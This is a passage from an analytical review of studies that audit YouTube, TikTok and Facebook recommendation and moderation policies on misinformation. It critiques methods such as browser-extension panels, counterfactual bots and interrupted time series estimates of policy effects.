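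This is plausible, but hashtag counts are a poor measure of what TikTok could recommend, because they include old videos and don't show how many recent ones promoted misinformation. Liking cooking videos also led the recommender to show more of them, so some of the shift away from vaccines was a response to the accounts' own behaviour. Most importantly, the main comparison covers a single period in September 2025, so it can show that TikTok treated subjects differently, but not whether TikTok had changed its treatment or kept a promise. The study could be a good baseline for a later audit, because the researchers have published their analysis code and offer their labelled data on request.

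### Browsing outside YouTube

Even a carefully scripted account may lack information that YouTube has about real people. Google can collect data on which other sites people visit through its advertising and analytics tools, and may use this data to personalise its services. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested whether reading news on other websites changes the YouTube home page.

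The researchers ran 100 automated browsers that were not logged in to Google. Each browser first played a sports video, because YouTube otherwise left the home page empty. The browsers then opened 20 news articles a day for five days, except for a control group that opened none. One group opened articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, while others opened news from various political positions. The researchers ran the experiment in Chrome, which allowed tracking, and in Brave, which blocked it.

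To detect misinformation, the researchers converted the titles and transcripts of recommended videos into numerical representations of their meaning and compared these with false claims collected by PolitiFact. The average similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but did not rise in Brave.

The difference between the browsers suggests that tracking may have an effect, but these preliminary results do not show that YouTube recommended more misinformation. A video debunking a false claim or ordinary news on the same subject can also be very similar to the claim. Chouaki and colleagues give no separate figure for the control group and do not say whether the increase is statistically significant.

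If browsing on other sites affects YouTube's recommendations, two accounts with identical YouTube histories could receive different ones because one browser allows tracking and the other doesn't. The 2019 and 2021 YouTube audits used different browsers and ad-blocking software, but neither used its accounts to read news on other sites, so tracking is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their results. Tracking is a bigger problem when applying those results to real users, whose browsing elsewhere may affect what YouTube shows them.

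## What real users are shown, and how much comes from their own choices

Audits with logged-out browsers or scripted accounts do not show what real users receive. Outsiders cannot look this up because, as *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* points out, only social scientists who work for YouTube can use its data on users' activity.

Researchers can instead recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the recommendations on their screens. In their 2022 review, Yesilada and Lewandowsky found only two studies that had done this. Some extensions only record what people are shown as they browse normally, which comes closest to measuring exposure. Others also choose which videos to play, which makes users easier to compare but shows only what YouTube would recommend if they followed the researchers' viewing rules.

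### Election fraud videos in 2020 and 2022

*Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people who doubted the 2020 US election result received more recommendations about election fraud. The data were collected between 29 October and 8 December 2020, the day before YouTube announced it would remove false claims of widespread fraud.

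The researchers recruited 361 American users through Facebook advertisements. Each participant logged in to YouTube, started from a randomly assigned seed video and clicked on 20 recommendations according to a fixed rule, such as always choosing the second one. A browser extension recorded about 410 recommendations per person. Software then grouped the videos by the words in their titles, descriptions and tags. The researchers counted the videos in the group whose text had the most words about election fraud.

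The participants least concerned about fraudulent ballots received about four of these videos, and the most concerned received about 12. The videos made up roughly 0.9% of recommendations to the least concerned and still only 2.9% to the most concerned. Because the researchers controlled what participants clicked, the difference probably came from what YouTube already knew about each account, such as its viewing history or subscriptions.

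Not all of the eight additional videos contained misinformation. The researchers labelled 1,312 videos from this group by hand. Of these, 82 supported the fraud claims, 84 reported them neutrally, 123 opposed them, and the rest were about something else. The most sceptical users received a larger proportion of supporting videos than others did, but opposing videos were still more common. The researchers labelled the videos in 2021, after YouTube had removed many videos about fraud, so they probably missed some of the worst. Only about 2% of the recommended videos were missing, so this is unlikely to change the result much.

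Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, tested how YouTube handled the same claims in 2022, when the removal rule was in force. Their browser extension ran on the computers of 99 American users for nine days. Each day, in both a window signed in to the user's account and a private window, it played five seed videos for two minutes each, followed the "Up Next" recommendation five times from each seed, and ran 88 searches. Of the 45 seeds, 15 supported claims of election fraud, 15 were neutral and 15 opposed the claims. The extension spent three days on each group and deleted the history it had created before starting the next.

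For 84 of the 88 searches, the results leaned towards videos opposing the claims. The exceptions included "voting machine fraud" and "ballots thrown out". Searches about fraud produced more opposing videos than general searches about the election. The signed-in and private windows showed almost the same results, so logged-out audits of search seem to be a fair guide to what real users find, at least on this subject.

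The Up Next recommendations in the two windows were very different, but the amount of misinformation in them did not differ significantly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that YouTube still had an echo chamber, because the misinformation score was highest after supporting seeds and lowest after opposing ones. Their breakdown of individual steps gives a weaker picture. Adding up all the steps that led to a supporting video gives these shares:

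| Seeds | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting the claims | 1.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Neutral | 3.3% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Opposing the claims | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Among Democrats, independents and Republicans, neutral seed videos led to more misinformation than supporting ones. Even after supporting seeds, more of the recommended videos opposed the claims than supported them, yet the reported score was positive. The score probably includes the seed itself, which would raise it whatever YouTube recommended next. The differences between the groups are also uncertain, because the classifier mislabelled about 9% of videos and used a channel's political leaning to label its videos.

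The audit is good evidence that YouTube's search results mostly opposed the fraud claims in 2022, but it does not show whether the removal rule was responsible. It has no measurement from before the rule, and the 2020 study cannot fill that gap because it used different seeds, clicks and labels. An old video that supports the claims does not prove that YouTube broke its promise, because the rule covered only videos uploaded from 9 December 2020 onwards.

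### Audiences and creators

If YouTube recommends more fraud videos to people with certain histories, it also matters how they came to have those histories. Munger and Phillips (2022) argue in *Right-Wing YouTube* that audiences and creators explain the growth of far-right video better than the recommender does. They reject what they called the "Zombie Bite" theory. As Horta Ribeiro (2019) describes it in a commentary on an earlier version of their paper, the theory is that YouTube's algorithm learned to show people far-right videos to keep them watching, and so put them at risk of radicalisation.

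Munger and Phillips think that much of the far-right audience already existed, but that television and newspapers offered it little that matched its views. YouTube made such material cheap to produce. One person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour, and fans can pay the creator directly. Viewers who are socially isolated or distrust established media may also find a community in the comments. In this account, the recommender mainly helps people find videos that suit their existing views.

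Munger and Phillips examined 35 right-wing channels. Views of the two more extreme groups of channels rose between 2013 and 2016, then fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though these channels were uploading more videos. Views of more conventional conservative channels kept growing or levelled off. YouTube's announced demotion began in January 2019, so it can't have started the decline, which began a year and a half earlier. Munger and Phillips suggest, as a hypothesis, that viewers switched to conventional conservative channels once there were more of them.

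Because this decline began before the 2019 pledge, a researcher who compared 2018 with 2019 could mistake an existing trend for an effect of the policy. This risk applies to far-right politics but not necessarily to other subjects, since recommendations of conspiracy videos peaked around the end of 2018.

The view counts are weaker evidence about demand, because they do not show how viewers reached the videos. Fewer views per video could mean people had lost interest or YouTube was recommending the videos less. YouTube may have changed its ranking before 2019 without announcing it. Munger and Phillips acknowledge that they cannot fully separate viewers' interest from the algorithm's influence.

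Demand can also change what creators produce. *The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) gives audience measurement a central role in this, because creators see their views and likes and adapt their videos accordingly. Recommendations affect those numbers, so creators who seem to be responding to their audience may be responding partly to the recommender.

### Subscriptions and outside links

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, used a browser extension to record what 1,181 American adults watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them. The extension collected data for a median of 133 days per person between 21 July and 31 December 2020, while participants browsed as usual.

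The researchers used existing lists to identify 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and 290 "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists. Neither category is the same as misinformation. Joe Rogan's channel, for example, accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

Only 15% of participants watched a video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of the views of alternative channels' videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%.

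About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos followed a visit to a page outside YouTube (52% for alternative videos and 47% for extremist ones). The figure for ordinary videos was about 41%, so outside links are important but less distinctive than they may seem. The clearest difference was in which sites people came from, with 9% of extremist views following a visit to an alternative social network such as Gab or 4chan.

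Chen and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead people to more extreme material. They applied four conditions one after another:

| Condition, added to those above | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The user followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
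| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

These results make it unlikely that YouTube was often leading ordinary viewers to extremist channels in late 2020. But the last two conditions exclude anyone already subscribed to such a channel, including people who first found it through a recommendation years earlier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations before 2019 may have shaped people's subscriptions and attitudes, and they regard their figures as a lower bound.

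YouTube's claim of a 70% reduction covers only recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. In this study, a channel's own subscribers accounted for 61% of views of alternative channels and 55% of views of extremist channels. If borderline content has a similar audience, YouTube's figure leaves out the people who watch most of it.

### Copying real users with bots

Neither browsing records nor ordinary audits show what the same person would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to find out in early 2023. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. Their main experiment used 125 of these histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with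 heavy far-right viewing, and worked as follows:

1. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, in the order in which the real user had watched them. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four.
2. One account, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos from the real user's history.
3. The other three chose their next 60 videos by following recommendations. One always took the top video in the watch-next list, one picked at random from the first 30 in that list, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the home page.
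4. The researchers gave each video a score for the political leaning of its channel, and compared the accounts.

They define the user's preference as

preference = score of the control account − score of the account following recommendations

A positive result means that the real user watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have led to. The differences were small for centrist users. For far-right users, the recommendations led to more moderate videos than the ones they watched, and the gap grew with the number of far-right videos they had watched. In the comparison with the top recommendation, each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap, so 30 would add about 0.09, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores (0.08).

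A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube responds when a user's viewing changes. Accounts that had copied a far-right viewer's history switched to copying a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the watch-next list after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

The first experiment isolates the effect of letting YouTube's recommendations determine which videos are watched from the 61st onwards. The four accounts start with the same history, so differences in earlier viewing cannot explain why they diverge. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that, in 2023, simply accepting YouTube's recommendations would have drawn far-right viewers further to the right.

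But the control account's videos include those that the real user found through recommendations, so it does not show what the user would have watched without a recommender. Suppose YouTube offers someone 20 videos at a time, two of them far-right, and they always choose one of those two. A bot choosing at random would pick a far-right video 10% of the time, compared with 100% for the user. The method would attribute the whole gap of 90 percentage points to the user's preference, even if the user would never have found those videos without recommendations.

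The comparison leaves out the recommender's past influence for the same reason. If a recommendation in 2018 led someone to subscribe to a far-right channel, that channel's videos could fill their history in 2021 and count as their preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues recognise that preferences and recommendations influence each other, but their comparison starts too late to measure that earlier influence.

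They also measured partisanship, so a moderate channel that spreads health misinformation would look harmless. The experiment can't test the 2019 pledge either. YouTube's changes may be why the recommendations were moderate by 2023, but checking this would require the old version of YouTube, which no longer exists.

Researchers can also change the recommendations and let real people choose. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. In one version of the experiment, most of the four had the same political perspective as the video they had just watched, while in the other, half did. The difference had little effect on political polarisation. This design separates the recommender's influence from the user's choices more cleanly than the bots do, but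 it covers only a single session, so it doesn't measure effects over months or years.

Researchers can also test whether popularity alone explains what a platform recommends. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that its automated accounts received recommendations that leaned Republican. The researchers then modelled what TikTok would have recommended based only on measures such as views, likes and follower numbers, and compared this with what the accounts received. The comparison is useful, but these measures reflect TikTok's own recommendations as well as demand, because a video that TikTok recommends widely will also collect more views and likes.

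### Small averages and heavy viewers

The main objection to emphasising demand is that small average effects can hide heavy exposure among a few people. In Chen and colleagues' data, 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. People who watched at least one alternative video spent an average of 26 minutes a week on alternative channels, but the median was about one minute.

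An average can therefore improve greatly while the heaviest viewers see no change. Suppose 990 of 1,000 users each receive ten harmful recommendations a month, and the other ten users receive 500 each. If the platform removes 90% of the first group's harmful recommendations and none of the second's, the total falls from 14,900 to 5,990. The platform could truthfully report a drop of about 60%, although nothing has changed for the ten most exposed users.

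Even rare events can affect many people on a platform of YouTube's size. If 3% of 100 million users followed a recommendation to an extreme channel they had not sought out, that would be three million people. Bisbee and colleagues found that YouTube showed fraud videos most often to the people most likely to believe them, which an average across all users would not reveal.

This objection is a convincing criticism of averages, but it does not show that recommendations created the heavy viewers. Most of the viewing Chen and colleagues recorded came from subscribers, and the bots that copied the heaviest far-right viewers received more moderate videos when they followed recommendations. The evidence about such people is also thin, because the 0.6% of the 1,181 participants who did most of the extremist viewing were only about seven people, and the bot experiment had only 17 histories in its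 most extreme group.

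## Estimating an effect from the date of an announcement

Few people recorded YouTube's recommendations before January 2019, but researchers can recover old posts from Twitter and Reddit and count how often people shared certain videos before and after an announcement. They often estimate a policy's effect from these counts with an interrupted time series. This method uses the counts from before the announcement to predict what later counts would have been without it, and treats the difference between the predicted and actual counts as the policy's effect.

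### Level, trend and comparison series

Public health researchers use the method to evaluate new laws. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, they estimated that admissions after the ban were about 11% lower than the earlier trend predicted.

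An event can change the level of a series, its trend, or both. A change in level is a sudden step up or down, while a change in trend makes the series rise or fall at a different rate from then on. A common form of the equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the outcome on day T, and the event happens on day T₀. X is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the daily trend before the event, β₂ is the change in level, and β₃ is the change in the daily trend.

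Suppose people share a group of videos 1,000 times a day at first, and the daily number of shares grows by two each day. On day 100 the platform announces a policy. Daily shares immediately drop by 120, then fall by three each day. On day 140 the old trend predicts 1,280 shares, but the actual number is 960, so the estimated effect on that day is −320 shares. A researcher who compared only the averages before and after the announcement would find a fall from 1,100 to 1,020 and miss most of the effect, because sharing had been growing.

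Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what kind of change to expect. If they instead choose whichever kind fits the data best, they are more likely to mistake chance for an effect. For the smoking ban, a sudden change in level made sense because the heart risks of passive smoking disappear quickly. YouTube promised a gradual change, so it is natural to expect a change in trend. But a gradual loss of public interest would produce much the same trend.

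The method also assumes that the old trend would have continued without the policy. This assumption is often reasonable for slow changes, such as the growth of a platform, but it fails if something else happens at about the same time. For example, the longest US government shutdown up to then ended on 25 January 2019, the day of YouTube's announcement, and probably changed what people posted about politics.

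A comparison series can help rule out such events. If sharing of conspiracy videos and cookery videos falls by the same amount, a conspiracy policy is probably not the reason. In *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018) warn that the policy must not affect the comparison series, even indirectly. If a health service discourages doctors from prescribing one drug, they may prescribe a similar one instead, so the second drug is a poor comparison for the first.

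When a company changes a policy in only some countries, researchers can compare trends there with trends in other countries. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta is testing Community Notes, which users write, in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checking.

### YouTube links on Twitter and Reddit

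Buntain and colleagues used an interrupted time series to test whether YouTube's January 2019 change affected sharing on other platforms. They measured how often people shared YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit from October 2018 to May 2019, about four months on each side of the announcement. They examined three groups of videos that YouTube might have demoted:

- the 6,752 conspiracy videos from the daily record of YouTube's recommendations
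- videos from conspiracy-oriented channels, whether or not each video was about a conspiracy theory
- videos from the Alternative Influence Network, the political channels that YouTube recommended much less often from mid-February 2019

Videos from mainstream news channels served as the comparison. The main terms of the equation are

log(Yₜ) = φ log(Yₜ₋₁) + β₂Xₜ + β₃Dₜ + error

Yₜ is the amount of sharing on day t, and Yₜ₋₁ is the amount on the day before. Xₜ changes from 0 to 1 at the announcement, so β₂ measures the change in level. Dₜ is the number of days since the announcement, so β₃ measures the trend after it. With logarithms, small coefficients are approximately percentage changes.

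The equation includes the previous day's sharing because a video that many people share on Monday usually gets many shares on Tuesday too. Treating the two days as independent would overstate how much evidence the series contains.

The estimates differ considerably between the groups:

| Group | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | Down about 0.8% a day | Down about 0.6% a day |
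| Alternative Influence Network | Down about 0.3% a day | Down about 0.3% a day |
| Conspiracy-oriented channels | No significant change | Level up about 16% |
| Mainstream news | Upward trend | Upward trend |

The daily figures understate the decline because each day's fall also lowers the next day's starting point. For conspiracy videos on Twitter, φ is about 0.4, so about 40% of one day's change carries over to the next. The first day's fall is 0.8%. The second day's is 0.8% plus 40% of the first, or 1.1%, and the third day's is about 1.25%. The daily fall settles at

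β₃ ÷ (1 − φ) = −0.8% ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ −1.3%

At this rate, sharing halves about every 53 days and is about 80% lower by the end of May. Without the adjustment, the fall would seem to be about 64%.

An 80% fall in sharing is surprisingly large. YouTube's recommendations of conspiracy videos fell by about 70% between their peak and early June. People also find videos through searches, subscriptions and links, so if only recommendations had changed, sharing should have fallen by less than 70%. Recommendations of these particular videos may have fallen further than those of conspiracy videos overall, but the size of the decline is a reason to look for other causes.

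### Other explanations for the decline

The age of the videos may be the most important alternative explanation for the decline. People share most videos mainly when they are new, and the list of conspiracy videos was fixed. If sharing of a typical video halves every 53 days, sharing of a fixed list will fall by 1.3% a day even if YouTube changes nothing. How much this matters depends on how many of the videos were already online before the announcement.

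The results for conspiracy-oriented channels make it more plausible that the ageing list of videos explains the decline. That group included all the channels' available videos, so newer uploads could replace older ones in the series. Sharing of these videos did not fall significantly on Twitter and rose on Reddit. YouTube may have demoted only some of the channels' videos, but an ageing list would produce the same difference between the two groups.

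The printed equation has no intercept and no term for the trend before the announcement. If the fitted model also lacked them, β₃ would measure how fast sharing fell after 25 January, not how much faster it fell than before. A decline that had begun in December would then look like an effect of the policy. The end of the "conspiracy boom" that Faddoul and colleagues described could have caused such a decline.

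The start date is also a problem, because YouTube had apparently begun demoting videos before 25 January and phased in the rest of the change afterwards. A wrong date can distort both the size and the shape of the estimated effect. Suppose sharing stayed constant until the end of March and then suddenly fell by 70%. A model with one change in level and one change in trend, both on 25 January, would estimate a steady decline of about 1.4% a day. It would also estimate that sharing had jumped by almost 40% on the day of the announcement, because a straight line can fit the later drop only by starting too high. Researchers can check whether another date fits better, but they then risk choosing one that fits by chance.

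YouTube also stopped letting users automatically tweet every video they uploaded or liked after 31 January, less than a week after the announcement (Weiss, 2019, *YouTube Axes Ability To Automatically Share Video Uploads, ‘Likes’ On Twitter*). This makes its effect on Twitter difficult to separate from the announcement's. However, removing the option should have caused a sudden drop, and the model found a continuing decline. The removal also cannot directly explain the decline on Reddit, because the option covered only Twitter and Google+.

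A general loss of interest in YouTube links is unlikely, since sharing of mainstream news videos grew on both platforms. But the comparison with news can't rule out that people lost interest in conspiracy theories while news became more popular. News channels may also have gained from the policy, since YouTube had to recommend something in place of conspiracy videos and had said it would promote authoritative sources. If a policy reduces sharing of conspiracy videos by 20% and raises sharing of news by 10%, comparing the two would overstate the fall as 27%.

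Videos about space, history or health without conspiracy claims might be a better comparison, because they probably share more of their audience with the conspiracy videos. They could also gain from the policy, but researchers could check whether several such groups changed in the same way.

Buntain and colleagues had no list of demoted videos, so they chose two groups of videos that other audits had found YouTube recommending less often. Each group could still include videos that YouTube had not demoted, which would make the effect on the demoted ones look smaller. If demoted videos accounted for half of a group's shares and those shares fell by 40%, the group's total would fall by only 20%.

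Sharing is also an indirect measure of what people watch. Most viewers never post a link, and those who do may be unusually committed. If YouTube stops recommending a video, its supporters might share it more often to compensate. But Chen and colleagues found that many views of alternative and extremist channels follow a visit to another site, so a decline in sharing matters in itself.

The study is therefore moderate evidence that sharing of some demoted videos fell after the announcement, and much weaker evidence about how much of the fall YouTube caused. The decline on Reddit and the growth in news sharing rule out some simple explanations, but sharing could still have fallen because the videos were getting older or because people were losing interest in conspiracy theories.

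### Likes on anti-vaccine Pages

On 7 March 2019, Facebook promised to rank anti-vaccine groups and Pages lower. Gu, Dor and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this announcement in *The impact of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policy on user endorsements*. They examined likes on 63,145 posts from 106 anti-vaccine Pages and 27,405 posts from 66 pro-vaccine Pages, all dated from September 2018 to September 2019. They conclude that the policy slightly reduced likes on anti-vaccine posts and had little or no effect on pro-vaccine posts.

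The averages do not show a reduction. Anti-vaccine posts received 64.2 likes on average before the announcement and 65.6 afterwards. The reduction appears only in comparison with an upward trend that the model extends beyond March. For anti-vaccine posts, the estimated effect of the policy on likes per post is

effect on day T = 153.2 − 0.838T

This version of the equation counts days from the start of the study, so the positive number is the effect it gives for day 0, about 188 days before the policy began. It does not mean that the policy first increased likes by 153. When the policy began, the estimated effect was around −4 likes. Gu and colleagues report the effect for day 210, the average day in their data, when it was −23. For the last day, the same formula gives about −175, although the average post had 66 likes. A straight line cannot describe the effect over the whole period, so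 the reported size depends heavily on which day the researchers chose.

The comparison with pro-vaccine Pages is also less reassuring than the conclusion suggests:

| Estimated change on day 210 | Anti-vaccine | Pro-vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per post | −23 | −52 |
| Likes per post for every 1,000 subscribers | −0.74 | −0.70 |

Both changes in likes per post were statistically significant. After the adjustment for subscribers, the two estimates were almost the same size, but only the anti-vaccine change was significant because the pro-vaccine estimate was less precise. Gu and colleagues tested the level and the trend separately and found no significant effect on pro-vaccine posts, but the level and trend estimates together imply a fall. Something other than the policy may therefore have reduced likes on both kinds of Pages relative to their earlier trends.

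Gu and colleagues describe the volume of anti-vaccine posts as steady, but their totals work out to about 136 posts a day before the policy and 183 afterwards. Likes per post stayed almost the same, so total likes per day rose by more than a third. Some of this increase could be an artefact, because the researchers collected the posts in November 2020 and missed any that had already disappeared. Even so, the effect on the average post is a poor measure of the effect on a Page's total reach if its administrators post more.

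Facebook had not confirmed when it began applying the policy, so the researchers used the date of the announcement. Their results were similar when they tried other dates. This makes a small error in the date less worrying, but does not resolve any problems with the comparison.

### Engagement after Facebook's removals

Facebook began removing much more vaccine misinformation in late 2020. On 18 November it took down Stop Mandatory Vaccination, one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. On 3 December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that repeatedly posted them. In February 2021 it extended this policy to vaccines in general.

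Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, tested whether these removals reduced engagement, meaning the total number of likes, comments, shares and other reactions. They followed 206 anti-vaccine and 110 pro-vaccine pages and groups. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The researchers used the year up to 15 November 2020 to predict posts and engagement until the end of February 2022, and compared these predictions with what happened:

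| Compared with the predicted trend | Anti-vaccine | Pro-vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on pages | −51% | −28% |
| Engagement on pages | −27%, not significant | −22% |
| Posts in groups | −68% | +15%, not significant |
| Engagement in groups | +33% | +9%, not significant |

By the end, Facebook had removed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups. The number of posts fell sharply, but the researchers found no lasting fall in engagement. In groups, the average anti-vaccine post attracted about four times as much engagement as earlier trends predicted. Counting removed posts would therefore have been a very misleading way to measure the change in attention to the remaining content.

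The evidence is less clear for pages, where the 95% confidence interval runs from a 72% fall in engagement to a 90% rise. The removals could have had a large effect that the study could not detect. The interval is wide partly because the researchers used 52 weeks of data to predict the next 67. In groups, the 33% rise was significant compared with the earlier trend, but not compared with the change in pro-vaccine groups.

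COVID-19 vaccines became available in December 2020, the same month as Facebook's main announcement, so interest in vaccines, including doubts about them, would probably have grown anyway. If engagement in anti-vaccine groups would have doubled without the removals, a 33% rise would mean that the removals had reduced it by a third.

Broniatowski and colleagues compared anti-vaccine with pro-vaccine groups to deal with this problem, since news about vaccines should affect both. But there were only eight pro-vaccine groups, and Facebook removed three of them, which weakens the comparison because the comparison groups should not be affected by the policy. The vaccine rollout may also have increased interest in anti-vaccine claims more than in pro-vaccine posts.

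The way the researchers chose their sample could explain some of the fall in posts. They picked pages and groups that had been posting actively about vaccines just before 15 November, and very active groups tend to become less active over time. Pro-vaccine pages, chosen the same way, also posted less afterwards. A second sample of anti-vaccine groups, chosen in July 2021, had about as much engagement as before the policy, so some of the audience may have moved to groups missing from the first sample.

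### Penalties with their own dates

A policy that applies to different accounts at different times is easier to test, because one news event cannot explain drops that happen at different times. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek studied Facebook's policy of reducing the distribution of "repeat offenders" in *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* (2022). A Facebook employee had told a journalist that an account could become a repeat offender after sharing two false items within 90 days.

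Facebook announced in September 2020 that it would apply the policy to groups, but did not say when. Vincent and colleagues searched for the wording of the notice Facebook sent to group administrators and found 100 posts in which administrators had shared it. Three were from June and July 2020, which suggests an early test, and most of the others appeared after 23 February 2021. A researcher who used the announcement as the start date would have treated about five months without general enforcement as if the policy were in force.

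The researchers compared engagement per post or article in periods with and without a penalty. They compared the 30 days before and after the notice for groups that had shared it, and inferred the penalty periods for the other groups from links that fact-checkers had rated false.

| Sample | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|
| 81 groups that had shared Facebook's notice | −16% |
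| 138 groups that had repeatedly shared false links | −31% |
| 275 websites with widely shared false articles | −41% |
| 168 other websites with false articles | −47% |

These results are fairly good evidence of demotion. An earlier study by Théro and Vincent found no similar drop in engagement among groups in 2019 and 2020, before general enforcement. If engagement dropped because a false story had gone viral just before the penalty and groups then returned to normal, a similar drop should have appeared in those years too.

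Another possible cause is that Meta, according to PolitiFact, also reduced the distribution of each post that its fact-checkers had found false. This probably explains little of the drop for the groups that had shared the notice, because they posted a median of about 14 times a day before the notice. Two demoted posts among more than 400 in a month would barely affect the average unless they had been exceptionally popular.

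A separate penalty is harder to rule out. Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (May 2021) announced that the company would also reduce the distribution of posts from individual accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation. If the same members posted false stories in several groups, penalties against those members could have caused some of the drop in the groups.

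The estimates may also be too small. Vincent and colleagues did not have Facebook's full list of fact-checks, so they must have counted some penalised periods as normal and some normal periods as penalised. For the smallest estimate, they relied on groups whose administrators chose to complain in public, and these groups may not be typical.

Penalised groups did not change much. Their median number of posts a day fell from 14.4 to 11.9, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and about 10% of their links still led to low-credibility websites. Administrators could also restore a group's distribution by deleting the false post, without changing what they posted next.

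Total engagement with the groups showed no trend during 2021, but the penalties may still have reduced engagement. Groups moved in and out of penalty periods throughout the year, so the total could stay constant even if each penalty reduced engagement while it lasted. A few large groups could also determine the total while the median group lost almost a third of its engagement per post. The data covered less than two months before enforcement, which is too little to show what would have happened without the policy.

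Total Facebook engagement with the websites rose until mid-2020 and then declined until the end of 2021. Sharing of the same websites on Twitter followed a similar pattern, even though Twitter had no comparable partnership with fact-checkers. Vincent and colleagues therefore concluded that something other than Facebook's partnership had probably caused the decline. Without the Twitter data, the decline could easily have looked like a success for Facebook. The comparison is useful, although lower visibility on Facebook could also have reduced sharing on Twitter.

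### Replacement by adjacent content

When a platform demotes or removes some content, people may turn to similar material that its policy does not cover. The 16% rise in Reddit sharing of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels could be an example. The channels' creators may have adapted to YouTube's change, or their audience may have shared other videos in place of the demoted ones. But the channels could also have posted more videos or covered a popular subject, and the rise does not show that the same people replaced one kind of video with another.

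Broniatowski and colleagues found more direct signs of replacement on Facebook. Links to the alternative platforms BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common in anti-vaccine pages and groups. In the groups, the odds that a post linked to a low-credibility website were 21% higher than the earlier trend predicted. The researchers also simulated the removals, and the simulation matched the later data best when they assumed that demand moved to the remaining pages and groups instead of disappearing.

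They also found that the remaining anti-vaccine pages devoted more of their posts to several kinds of potentially prohibited claims. The odds of a post being about severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41% higher than predicted. This is hard to attribute to Facebook's removals, because hardly anyone had received these vaccines during the earlier period, so posts about their side effects would have become more common under any policy. Several misleading topics also increased in anti-vaccine groups, but by less than in pro-vaccine groups, so the researchers did not attribute that increase to the policy.

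An audit that tracks only the content a platform has targeted can miss other misleading content taking its place. Suppose a platform recommends 100 posts with plainly false claims about vaccines and 200 misleading posts that its rules allow. After a new policy, it recommends 20 false posts and 260 misleading ones. Recommendations of false posts have fallen by 80%, but the combined total has fallen only from 300 to 280, or about 7%.

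The content that remains can do more harm overall than the content a platform targets. VaccineNation summarises a study that found Facebook users saw far more unflagged stories casting doubt on vaccines than misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. The researchers estimated that the two together lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 2.3 percentage points per US Facebook user, and that unflagged stories from mainstream websites caused almost all of this effect. Many of these stories contained no deliberate falsehood, so demoting every false claim would still have left them in people's feeds.

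## What happened when policies were withdrawn

If a rule kept content off a platform or out of its recommendations, some of that content should return when the rule is withdrawn. Withdrawal is therefore a useful second test of whether the rule worked. Recommendations of conspiracy videos may have fallen in 2019 partly because a boom had ended. But if a fall when a rule began was followed by a rise when it ended, explaining both changes without the rule would require two coincidences.

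The two halves of the test differ in how informative they are, because a platform can delete thousands of videos in a day, but after it withdraws the rule, creators have to decide to come back and viewers have to look for them. A rise after a withdrawal is good evidence that the rule had worked. If there is no rise, the rule may have been useless, or it may have worked so well that little was left to return.

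### YouTube's reversal on the 2020 election

On 2 June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud, errors or glitches in the 2020 and earlier US presidential elections. It said that removing them curbed some misinformation but could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing violence or other harm. Critics expected a flood of these claims. Barrett, one of the experts in VOA's *Experts Divided as YouTube Reverses Policy on Election Misinformation*, feared that people would exploit the change and that it would contribute to a wider loss of trust.

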